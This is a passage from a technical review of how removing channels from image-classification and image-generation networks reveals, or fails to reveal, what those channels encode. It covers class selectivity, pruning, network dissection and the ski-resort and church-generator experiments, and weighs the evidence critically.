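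A fixed-share removal can also mix channels whose effects have opposite signs. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, sort channels by cutting each one's connections to the next layer and measuring the change in the probability of the correct class. For each class, a statistical test compares the probabilities before and after the cut, with a 5% significance level. Their overall score for a channel is

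ξ = (1/M) · Σₓ ( p*(x) − p(x) ) / p(x)

where p(x) is the intact network's probability for the correct class of image x, p*(x) is the probability after the cut, and M is the number of images. A channel is neutral if the change is significant for no class. If the change is significant for at least one class, the channel is critical when ξ is negative and detrimental when ξ is positive.

In ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, 76.1% of channels were critical, 1.5% neutral and 22.4% detrimental. In ResNet-50, tested on ten ImageNet classes, 65.5% were critical, 27.4% neutral and 7.1% detrimental. The method removes neutral and detrimental channels without fine-tuning, and it could remove up to half of ResNet-18's parameters without reducing accuracy.

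The labels are only approximate. If the ten tests at the 5% level are independent, a channel with no effect has about a 40% chance of a significant result in at least one class. Bauvin and colleagues accept more false positives to protect channels that matter to only one class. Gains can also affect the score more than losses. The lowest contribution from an image is −1, when the correct class loses all its probability, but a rise from 1% to 11% contributes +10. A channel can therefore count as detrimental because of a few images that the network was already getting badly wrong.

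Bauvin and colleagues don't break the shares down by layer, so their results don't show whether detrimental channels are more common early or late. The results do suggest that removing a fixed share of a layer's channels might have little effect partly because gains from losing detrimental channels may offset losses from removing critical ones. A channel's category also depends on the order of testing. *C-SWAP* starts at the last layer and removes non-critical channels as it goes, so it tests early channels in a network whose later layers are already smaller.

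### From a layer's damage to its content

In most networks, removing the same share of channels from each layer removes different numbers of channels. Ten percent of a 64-channel layer is about 6 channels, and ten percent of a 512-channel layer is about 51. Removing equal numbers would be no fairer, since taking 51 channels from each would leave the smaller layer with 13. Width does not fully explain the VGG-19 profile, because conv4_3, conv5_1 and conv5_3 all have 512 channels, yet removing channels from them had very different effects.

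The same number of channels can carry different amounts of data in different layers. In the small networks of 2020, a first-layer channel passes on a map of 14 by 14 values after pooling, while a third-layer channel passes on a map of 3 by 3. Removing 32 channels therefore removes 6,272 values from the first layer's output but only 288 from the third's.

A layer's position also matters because every later layer depends on the output of the early ones, so damage to an edge detector can ruin recognition of a whole object several layers later. In a plain stack, information about the image has to pass through every layer. Silencing all the channels of any one convolutional layer in VGG-19 would therefore give every image the same output, and accuracy would fall to 0.1%. This is true even of conv5_1, where removing a quarter of the filters had little effect. A flat point in a depth profile shows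 that the network tolerated that particular removal, not that the layer is unimportant.

Redundancy also affects the result. If only one channel supplies a feature, removing a random 10% of the layer's channels has a 10% chance of removing that feature, and removing 25% has a 25% chance. If either of two channels can fully supply it, the chances of losing both are only about 1% and 6%, respectively. Layers with many duplicates should therefore show little damage when the share is small and deteriorate faster as it grows.

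Meyes and colleagues saw this kind of effect in a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits. Removing two particular units together made the network misclassify more than half of all the 6s, though it had recognized every one of those 6s when only one of the two units was missing. Redundancy could also explain why removing 25% of the channels in conv2_1, conv3_2 or conv3_3 of VGG-19 did so much more damage than removing 10%. But a prediction can also flip suddenly when gradual damage lets another class overtake the correct one, so a steep rise in damage does not prove that the layer had duplicate channels. Testing for duplicates requires measuring directly whether the remaining channels can supply what the removed ones did.

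A depth profile can show how much accuracy the trained network loses when a given share of a layer's channels is removed, with the channels chosen and replaced in a given way. Measuring the drop for each class also shows which classes depend on the layer. Neither measurement identifies the features that were lost, because the drop also depends on the layer's redundancy. A layer of texture detectors could produce the same drop as a layer of object-part detectors with similar redundancy. Two layers that encode the same features could also produce different drops if one had more spare copies of them.

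For example, the result for 2 and 7 in the digit network is an average over 100 random halves of a layer, so it does not identify any particular channel. Nor does it show that the last convolutional layer detects the slanting stroke that both digits usually have.

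## Removing one channel at a time

Researchers remove channels one at a time to find the ones that a class depends on. Two papers from 2018 did this and seemed to disagree about channels that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues found that removing such a channel did no more harm than removing any other, while Zhou and colleagues found that some classes depended heavily on these channels. Most of the disagreement arises because the two papers measured different things.

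### Class selectivity

Both papers use an index of class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience. For each test image, they average the channel's feature map over all positions, and then average the results over the images of each class. If μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, the channel's class selectivity is

s = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

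Average activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the selectivity s lies between 0 and 1. A channel that averages 6 on ski resorts and 2 on the other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Its selectivity would be 0 if it averaged 6 on every class, and 1 if it averaged 0 on every class except ski resorts.

A channel can have a selectivity close to 1 and still respond to several classes. Suppose a channel averages 5 on ten classes and 0 on the rest. Its selectivity is 0.36 in a network with 20 classes but 0.98 in a network with 1,000, because the additional classes with an average of 0 bring μ_rest close to zero. Selectivity values are therefore hard to compare between data sets with different numbers of classes.

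Morcos and colleagues point out another weakness: a channel with a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a channel's activity reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results. Neither index measures selectivity for a feature. For example, the class selectivity of a channel that responds only to beds depends on how many classes have beds in their photographs.

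### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues set one feature map at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on the test images rose. They calculated the rank correlation between this rise and the channel's selectivity. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels again did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

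In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage from removing it came from the early layers. In later layers, the two were unrelated.

The separate analysis matters because the pooled correlation of −0.428 mixes the effect of selectivity with that of depth. Selectivity rose with depth in this network, and removals did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Together, these trends would produce a negative correlation across the network even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. The layers also grow from 64 channels to 512, so one early channel is a much larger share of its layer. Since the negative relationship also appeared within early layers, depth cannot explain all of it. Plausibly, the early channels that matter most are those the network uses about equally for many classes, as the textbook account of edges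 and colours would predict.

Morcos and colleagues removed more and more channels from networks in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can learn only by memorizing, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, all trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Batch normalization also made networks more robust to removal and their channels less selective.

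Based on this, they suggested that highly selective channels might harm a network, and that studying the images that most excite a single channel might be misleading. They noted that they had not measured selectivity for features. The evidence for harm is indirect, since batch normalization changes many things about a network besides selectivity.

### Losses in particular classes

Zhou and colleagues removed single channels from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks they had trained on ImageNet and on Places. Their main example is channel 115 in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. This channel is most active on beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on the 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall drop, since they lower the average by (23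 + 15) / 365, or about 0.10 points.

Other channels had similarly narrow effects. Removing one that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a channel that responds to trade signs on a white background mainly lowered accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Zhou and colleagues chose these examples because they are clear, so the survey of whole layers is better evidence of how common such channels are.

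They ran that survey on three convolutional layers of the Places network and sorted the channels in each by their largest class accuracy drop. Removing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. For more than half the channels in conv5, however, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. A 10-point drop means 20 fewer test images classified correctly, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although picking the worst class for each channel still inflates the figure somewhat. The paper gives these class figures only for conv5, so the evidence that conv5 channels specialize is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the three layers.

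Zhou and colleagues also removed several conv5 channels together. For each class, they first removed the channel whose removal reduced accuracy on that class the most, then kept removing whichever remaining channel reduced it the most. On average, accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points after 5 removals and by more than 40 after 10. Removing random channels had a negligible effect. The paper doesn't mention using separate images to choose the channels and to measure accuracy. Using the same images for both may inflate the figures somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 40 points.

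### Why the correlations have opposite signs

Zhou and colleagues also report a positive correlation between a channel's selectivity and the "overall accuracy drop" from removing it, and explain that less selective channels cause larger drops. The two statements are consistent only if a drop is a negative number, such as accuracy after the removal minus accuracy before it. A loss of 3 points is then −3 and a loss of 1 point is −1, so a higher value means less damage.

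The positive correlation in their paper therefore agrees with the −0.428 from Morcos and colleagues, who counted damage as a positive number. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' negative correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop means that removing a more selective channel tends to do more damage to some class. The table restates their results for the Places network in words. It also includes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights.

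| Channels with a higher… | Overall accuracy lost | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Smaller | Larger |
| Correlation with one class's predicted probability | Smaller | Larger |
| Concept alignment | Smaller | Larger, but less strongly |
| L1 norm | Larger | Larger |

The first row contains both papers' findings, and a simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose that, in a network with 365 equally large classes, removing a selective channel lowers accuracy on one class by 36.5 points and doesn't affect the others. Overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points. If removing an unselective channel lowers accuracy on every class by 0.5 points, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. Measured by overall accuracy, the unselective channel is five times as important, but only removing the selective channel makes the network noticeably worse at any class.

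This reconciles the results well for networks with hundreds of classes, but less well for the CIFAR-10 network, where a large loss in one of the ten classes would show in the average. Removing selective channels from that network must have a weak effect for some further reason, such as other channels supplying the same information.

Selectivity also predicts only roughly which class a channel's removal will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights. They used the conv5 channels of three copies to fit a simple classifier that predicted the most damaged class from a channel's selectivity for every class. The classifier was right 38.08% of the time on the other two copies, far more often than guessing would be. A classifier based on concept alignment reached 38.67%, which Zhou and colleagues describe as better. If the two test layers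 have 256 channels each, as is usual in AlexNet, the difference is about three channels out of 512. The predictions were wrong for about six channels in ten in all versions of the test.

### Channels compared with random directions

Perhaps removing any single piece of a layer's activity would badly hurt some class, whether or not that piece was a channel. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing random directions. At each position in the image, the values of a layer's channels form a vector x, with one entry per channel. If r is a direction of length 1, removing it gives

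x′ = x − (r · x) r

When r points along one channel's axis, this sets that channel to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which is ordinary ablation. A random r is a mixture of all the channels. Zhou and colleagues removed such directions by rotating the space, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. The rotation alone changes nothing, because rotating back restores the original values.

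In conv5 of AlexNet and in the last group of layers in ResNet18, removing channels produced larger maximum class drops than removing random directions. Removing channels also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny. The result is evidence that training concentrates information about particular classes in individual channels.

A random direction is a weak baseline, though. In a layer of 256 channels, a typical random direction r gives each channel a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative. If only the bed channel is active, with a value of 16, then r · x is about 1 or −1, and removing r lowers the bed channel only to about 15.94. The comparison shows that channels matter more than arbitrary mixtures, but some carefully chosen mixture could matter even more to bedrooms than channel 115 does.

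*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an experiment that would test whether networks rely more on individual channels or on combinations of them. If networks rely on individual channels that detect curves, removing those channels should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the channels are. If networks rely more on combinations, removing a combination that detects curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any single channel. Zhou and colleagues' control covers only part of this test, because they didn't choose their directions to detect anything.

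### Batch normalization and dropout

How much a class depends on one channel also varies with how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, its accuracy stayed about the same, but the largest drops in class accuracy from removing a channel became smaller throughout the network. This fits Morcos and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10 that batch normalization lowers class selectivity while raising the mutual information between channels and classes. With batch normalization, information about a class seems to be spread over more channels, each of which helps with more classes.

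Zhou and colleagues zeroed the filters, which may leave a channel with a constant nonzero output in a network with batch normalization. They describe no step to prevent this, which complicates their comparison. The problem doesn't affect the results of Morcos and colleagues, who measured selectivity in the intact network and set activations to zero directly.

Dropout had a stronger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet, switching off a random half of the conv5 channels for each training batch. A class that depended on one channel would have lost it half the time, so training favoured spreading the information across more channels. After training, the largest class drop was much smaller for every channel in conv5, but the class drops in conv4, the layer before, were larger. Overall accuracy was 2% lower than without dropout in conv5.

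The networks trained with and without this dropout had the same layers and task, but class dependence peaked in different layers. A large drop in accuracy on one class after removing a channel from conv4 or conv5 therefore reflects the training method as well as the layer's depth.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used a different kind of experiment in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They argue that removing a channel from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective channels. Training adjusted all the other weights to work with the channel present, so removing it can do damage even if a different network, trained to use its channels more evenly, would have performed just as well. Removing a channel can also do no damage when other channels duplicate it, even if the property they share is essential.

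They therefore changed selectivity during training. A network normally learns by minimizing the cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

loss = cross-entropy − α · S

Here S is the average class selectivity, taken first over the channels in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't count more than narrow ones. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each value of α they trained 20 networks with different random seeds. The table shows the results of reducing selectivity. Tiny ImageNet is a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

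| Network and images | Usual selectivity | Reduced to | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Fell by 0.5 points |
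| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Fell by about 1 point |

Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the lowest strength they tried. With α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet20, strong rewards also left some channels permanently silent, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. But when they repeated the experiment with an activation function that prevents this, accuracy still collapsed.

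A penalized network might also keep its selectivity in combinations of channels, where the index cannot detect it. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the rotation that made its activity most selective. In ResNet18 and ResNet20, even this maximum fell on average as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not simply moved all the selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Networks can apparently do without selective individual channels near the output, but combinations of channels there remain about as selective as before.

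The effect of penalizing class selectivity also depended on depth. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized it only in the first three layers, accuracy improved in ResNet18 and barely changed in ResNet20. When they penalized it only in the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point, and only over a narrow range of penalties, while ResNet20 lost accuracy. They conclude that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

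These experiments are good evidence that a network can classify images well with little class selectivity in its channels. They don't contradict the finding about the bed channel, because they concern other networks that training had pushed towards a different solution. Even if AlexNet could have learned to recognize bedrooms without a bed channel, it could still depend on the one it developed in ordinary training. The penalty also applies to selectivity for classes rather than for features, so a network with a low selectivity score could still have channels for fur or wheels if many classes share those features.

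### Class-selective channels early in training

If selective channels are largely unnecessary, it is odd that ordinary training produces them in early layers. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through all the training images) and measuring selectivity after each one. After its initial layers, the network has four groups of convolutional layers, which they number 4 to 7 from early to late.

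Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch. In groups 4, 5 and 6 it then fell quickly for a few epochs, settling at about 0.2 to 0.3 in groups 4 and 5 and about 0.4 in group 6. In group 7 it stayed high and settled at about 0.7.

Ranadive and colleagues then removed channels cumulatively from one group at a time, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the fully trained network, random removal did more damage in groups 4 to 6, and removing the most selective channels first did more damage in group 7. The group 7 result differs from the earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues that selectivity had no relationship with damage in late layers. Morcos and colleagues removed one feature map at a time, whereas removing many selective channels together leaves fewer that could make up for the loss.

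Removing the most selective channels from groups 4 and 6 did more damage in the first epochs than later in training, after adjusting for the network's accuracy at each stage. The trend was less clear in group 5. In all three groups, removing random channels did more damage even in the early epochs, so the selective channels were never more important than the average channel.

To test whether the early rise is useful, Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to groups 4 to 6, at a strength of α = −20. Applying it from the start of training clearly reduced accuracy, which did not recover while the penalty stayed on. Starting it after one epoch or later made little difference. They conclude that successful training needs selective channels during a critical period, mainly the first epoch, and that the selective channels left in the early layers of a finished network are remnants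 of that period. They suggest the channels matter then because late layers might be using class information from early ones as a crude shortcut, which would fit the unusually similar activity of early and late layers in the first epochs.

The evidence for a critical period is incomplete. When Ranadive and colleagues turned the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so missing the early rise delayed learning but didn't prevent it. At α = −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in groups 6 and 7, but the strong penalty from the start was harmful there as well. Such a strong penalty may also disturb early learning in ways largely unrelated to the selective channels it is meant to suppress.

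### Switching off many channels at random

Removing one channel at a time can miss a channel's role if another can take its place. One way to avoid this is to switch off random sets of channels and estimate each channel's contribution from the results. Cui, Wang and Wang (2019) did this in *CHIP* with VGG16, trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and with a scene-recognition network.

The researchers placed a gate after every channel of the layer they were studying. An open gate lets the feature map through, and a closed one sets it to zero. In each trial, they picked at random how many gates to leave open, then which ones. They left the network's weights unchanged. They ran 100 trials for each of about 1.3 million training images, or about 130 million trials in total, and recorded the probability the network assigned to every class in each trial.

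For one class and one layer, they then found the channel weights w that minimize

½ · Σₙ h(n) · Σₛ f(s) · [ Σₖ wₖ · zₖ(s,n) − g(s,n) ]² + λ · Σₖ |wₖ|

Here g(s,n) is the probability of the class for image s with gates n, and zₖ(s,n) is the average value of channel k after the gates, which is zero if its gate is closed. The sum of wₖ · zₖ is the model's prediction of g, so the bracket is the prediction error. The factor f(s) is the probability that the intact network gave the class for image s, so the fit depends mostly on images that the network assigned to the class. The factor h(n) gives more influence to trials with few closed gates, where the network is closest to its normal state. The last term penalizes large weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of important channels for each class.

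The random gates help reveal duplicate channels. Suppose either of two channels is enough to identify a zebra. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both look dispensable. If the gates close half the channels at random, both are off in about a quarter of the trials, and the zebra probability falls in those trials. The fit can then give some weight to both channels, although a plain weighted sum cannot represent that either one is enough. The factor h(n) reduces the influence of trials with many closed gates, which are the most likely to remove both.

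The weights reflect differences between images as well as the effect of removal, because zₖ is the channel's activity and not just the state of its gate. A channel that happens to be more active in the clearest zebra photographs could receive a positive weight even if closing its gate had little effect. A fit to the gate states alone would separate the effect of removal from this correlation between activity and clarity.

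Cui and colleagues compared the weights for three classes in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. Only a small subset of channels was important for each class. Bullfrogs and tree frogs shared several important channels, while tree frogs and zebras shared hardly any. This fits the results for beds and waterfalls, where removing one channel hurt recognition of several related scenes, and suggests that late channels often represent something similar classes share. Three classes are too few to show how general the pattern is.

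To compare layers, they fitted separate weights at each of VGG16's five pooling layers, then used the weights for a photograph's class to combine its feature maps. At the first pooling layer, the combined map for a cat highlighted the animal's edges and textures. At the fourth, the map for a dog highlighted its eyes and ears. This progression from edges and textures to body parts agrees with the textbook account, but the evidence is a few selected photographs. Part of the contrast also comes from the size of the maps, since early maps have far more positions and can show edges too fine for late ones.

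## Matching channels to concepts and then removing them

The drop in each class's accuracy when a channel is removed shows which classes depend on that channel, but not what the channel responds to. Network dissection identifies this by comparing the parts of an image where the channel is most active with the parts that show a named concept, such as snow or a tree. Bau and colleagues combined this method with channel removal, first in a scene classifier and then in networks that generate images.

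### How network dissection assigns a label

The classifier was a VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers, trained to distinguish 365 kinds of scene. For each channel, the method works as follows.

1. Run held-out images through the network, record the channel's feature maps and enlarge them to a finer grid by interpolation.
2. Find the value that the channel exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images, and mark those positions.
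3. Mark the positions that show each concept on a list. A separate network, trained to outline things in photographs, does this for 1,825 objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
4. Measure how well the channel's marked region overlaps the region for each concept.
5. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest score.

The score is the intersection over union,

IoU = |A ∩ S| / |A ∪ S|

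where A is the set of positions where the channel exceeds its threshold and S is the set that shows the concept. It is one way of measuring concept alignment.

Suppose 100 photographs have 100 positions each, or 10,000 in total. The channel's top 1% is then 100 positions. If snow covers 300 positions and 80 of the channel's 100 lie on snow, the union has 100 + 300 − 80 = 320 positions and the score is 80 / 320 = 25%. If no other concept scores higher, the channel gets the label "snow".

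The score looks low for a channel with 80% of its strongest activity on snow because the channel's region always covers 1% of the positions, while snow covers 3%. Even if the whole region fell on snow, the score would be only 33%. For a concept that covers a quarter of all positions, the highest possible score is 4%.

A low score can also mean a poor match. Bau and colleagues leave channels that score below 4% out of their list of matched concepts. If 16 of the example channel's 100 positions were on snow, it would score 16 / 384, or 4.2%, and count as a match, even though the other 84 positions would be elsewhere. Still, 16 is well above chance, since 100 random positions would include about 3 on snow.

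Errors in the outlines also lower the scores. The network that draws them has a mean IoU of only 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the method that relied mostly on outlines drawn by people. That version had 1,197 concepts and marked only the top 0.5% of positions.

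### Matched concepts at different depths

In VGG-16, the channels of the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, they matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Conv5_3 matched the most object classes of any layer, and the number of parts peaked at conv5_1. Both layers have 512 channels and 14-by-14 maps, so the difference in object classes does not come from width or resolution.

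The evidence for a shift from parts to objects is mostly the rise in objects, because the fall from 25 parts to 22 is so small that it may depend on the 4% cut-off. Bau and colleagues also added four parts for each object class, which were the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object. If they did this for all 335 object classes, 1,340 of the 1,452 parts on their list are halves of objects. A channel with a part label might therefore respond to the upper half of a bed and not specifically to a headboard.

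The 2017 paper gives more detail for AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers. The table shows how many channels the paper's human raters found interpretable for each type of concept.

| Type of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
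| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable, out of all channels | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colours and textures make up 96% of the interpretable channels in conv1 and 18% in conv5, which agrees with the textbook account. The other concepts fit that account less well, since objects are already the largest group in conv3 and parts are not a large group in any layer.

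The list of concepts affects this profile. It has 584 objects and 468 scenes but only 47 textures and 11 colours, so a channel has many more chances to match an object than a texture or colour. It also has no category for edges, so an edge detector in conv1 is either labelled as something else or left unlabelled. Raters found that the automatic labels fit best in conv5 and less well in early layers, especially for textures. Some of the 22 "object" channels in conv2 may be responding to a colour or texture common on the object they were matched to.

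Both profiles describe when channels are active, not how the network uses them. The 25 parts matched in conv5_1 do not show that the classifier uses parts at that depth. In their main text, Bau and colleagues remove classifier channels only from conv5_3, so those removals cannot confirm the change from one layer to the next.

### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues removed the 512 channels in conv5_3 one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on the class "ski resort", rather than starting by looking for snow channels. The four channels whose removal lowered accuracy most were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed groups of channels and tested the network on separate images.

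| Channels removed from conv5_3 | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The pattern is similar for the other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 channels most important to each class, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 channels instead lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points.

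The experiment tests whether the 20 channels are necessary, meaning the network fails without them, and whether they are sufficient, meaning it succeeds with them alone. Neither property implies the other. For example, if two channels are exact duplicates, either one may be sufficient, but neither is necessary. For ski resorts, both properties nearly hold. The intact network scores 31.4 points above guessing. It keeps 27.7 of those points when only the 20 channels remain, and 3.5 when they are removed.

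The balanced test makes the evidence for sufficiency more convincing. A network that had lost 492 channels might call every image a ski resort. It would then get every ski resort right and every other scene wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 50% rather than the 77.7% observed.

The 20 channels are sufficient only in the sense that the network needs little else from conv5_3. The earlier layers stayed intact, and each of the 20 channels takes its input from every channel in conv5_2. The result also doesn't show that each of the 20 is necessary, since removing the top four alone caused 17.4 of the 27.9 points lost.

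The network also uses these channels to recognize classes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 percentage points, a net loss of about 256 correct classifications among the 36,500 validation images. Only 100 of the validation images are ski resorts, so more than half of that loss must come from other classes.

Bau and colleagues also found that, across the layer, channels ranked among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than channels important to one class or none. We would expect this if channels detect things that appear in many classes, since a snow detector would help recognize any snowy scene. But the pattern is a correlation, and channels with strong, clearly bounded activity could score well on both measures for other reasons.

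### Trees in an image generator

A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, whereas a classifier takes a picture as input. Bau and colleagues studied generators with 15 convolutional layers from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real photographs.

In a network that generates images of kitchens, the number of channels matching objects and parts peaked at a middle layer, layer5, where 19 channels matched objects, 41 matched parts, 6 matched colours and one matched a material. Concept channels therefore don't always become more common towards the output. A generator's last layers have to produce colours and fine detail, which is closer to what a classifier's early layers do. Resolution may also matter, since layer5's maps have 16 by 16 positions, close to the 14 by 14 of conv5_3.

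For the removal experiment, Bau and colleagues used another generator, trained on photographs of churches. They ranked the channels of layer4 by how well they matched trees and switched off the 20 best matches. Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and where a tree had hidden part of one, the generator filled in walls and windows.

This tests a label more directly than the ski-resort experiment did. In the classifier, Bau and colleagues chose channels by the damage their removal caused and then looked at the labels. In the generator, they chose channels by label and then measured the damage to the labelled objects. If the channels had only happened to be active near trees, it would be hard to explain why removing them made trees disappear but not buildings.

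Almost half the tree pixels remained, so other channels also help to draw trees. The same outlining network both picked the channels and counted the pixels, so if it tends to label other greenery as trees, the error affects both steps. The kitchen generator gives clearer evidence that an object can appear without its matched channel. The activity of a channel that matches windows predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated kitchen has a large window, yet some windows appear when the channel is inactive.

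Bau and colleagues also switched on the 20 channels in the church generator that best matched doors, forcing them to a high value at one position. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or sky. The same forced values produced doors of different sizes and styles in different places. These channels are sufficient to produce a door only in suitable surroundings.

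The generator results don't establish that channels play the same role in a classifier. A generator's tree channel helps produce the tree, so removing it can erase the tree from the image. A classifier's tree channel responds to an image that already exists, so removing it can only change how the network responds to the tree.

### From damage to meaning

The usual interpretation of the snow channel is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

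- The channel is most active on snow.
- Removing it makes the network worse at recognizing ski resorts.
- Snow is typical of ski resorts.
- Therefore, the channel supplies the network with evidence of snow.

The conclusion plausibly explains the premises but doesn't follow from them. For instance, the channel could detect large, bright, smooth surfaces. It would then be active on snow in most scene photographs, and removing it could harm recognition of ski resorts just as much. Testing the channel on images of white sand, salt flats and bathroom tiles would help to tell a snow detector from a detector of bright surfaces.

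Bau and colleagues tested a channel that matches airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%, on ImageNet photographs that the network had not seen in training. A threshold on the channel's peak activity separated the two airplane classes from the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. This is good evidence that the airplane label describes something real about the channel, and that a channel can be informative despite a low IoU.

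A channel can respond strongly to most airplanes even if most of the images that strongly activate it show something else. Suppose the classes are equally large and the threshold misclassifies 14.4% of airplanes and 14.4% of other images. Only 2 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are airplanes, so about 99% of the images above the threshold would show other objects.

The list of concepts is another source of error, because a channel can only receive a label from that list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a channel scores poorly if it matches a concept missing from the list. Such a channel may also receive the label of a similar concept. Human raters saw horizontal lines in one AlexNet channel that the method labeled "crosswalk". The difference matters for removal, because a detector of horizontal lines might also help the network recognize staircases and window blinds. Some channels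 match nothing recognizable. *ChannelExplorer* cites a count by Molnar in which 193 of the 512 channels in one VGG layer were not interpretable.

The method also keeps only the best label for each channel, even if the channel responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. It bases that label on the channel's peak activity, but removing the channel removes its weaker activity too. Suppose a channel has a value of 10 at the 1% of positions where it is strongest, all of them on snow, and a value of 2 on sky that covers another 40%. Averaged over all positions, snow contributes 0.1 and sky contributes 0.8. The label would be "snow", but eight ninths of the channel's total activity would come from sky. If removing the channel lowered accuracy on ski resorts, the loss of the sky signal could be the reason.

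The best-supported premise is that removing channels harms recognition of "ski resort", since accuracy fell from 81.4% to 64.0% on separate images. But that drop came from removing four channels together, so it doesn't show how much the snow channel contributed.

The fact that snow is typical of ski resorts adds little support, because people judged how well the labels fit after seeing them. Houses and trees are also typical of ski resorts, but they are just as typical of villages and farms. Many other concepts on the list of 1,825, including sky and people, would have seemed to fit equally well. A stricter test would use the label to predict which classes will lose accuracy before removing the channel. In the ablation study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, predictions from concept alignment were wrong more often than right.

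### Activity without the object

Another experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that a channel's activity can change while the visible objects stay the same. They made an adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The network classified their altered photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. Activity fell in the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It rose in channels for beds, heads and sofas, in places where the photograph showed none of these.

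Across 1,000 altered images, the channels whose activity changed most were those that mattered most to the original class or to the false one. This supports the claim that much of the network's decision depends on these channels. The result is partly unavoidable, because an attack can only change the network's answer by changing values that the answer depends on.

The same result weakens the claim that the channel detects snow, because the channel responded less even though the snow was still there. Its label describes how it behaves on ordinary photographs and may not be accurate for images made to mislead the network.

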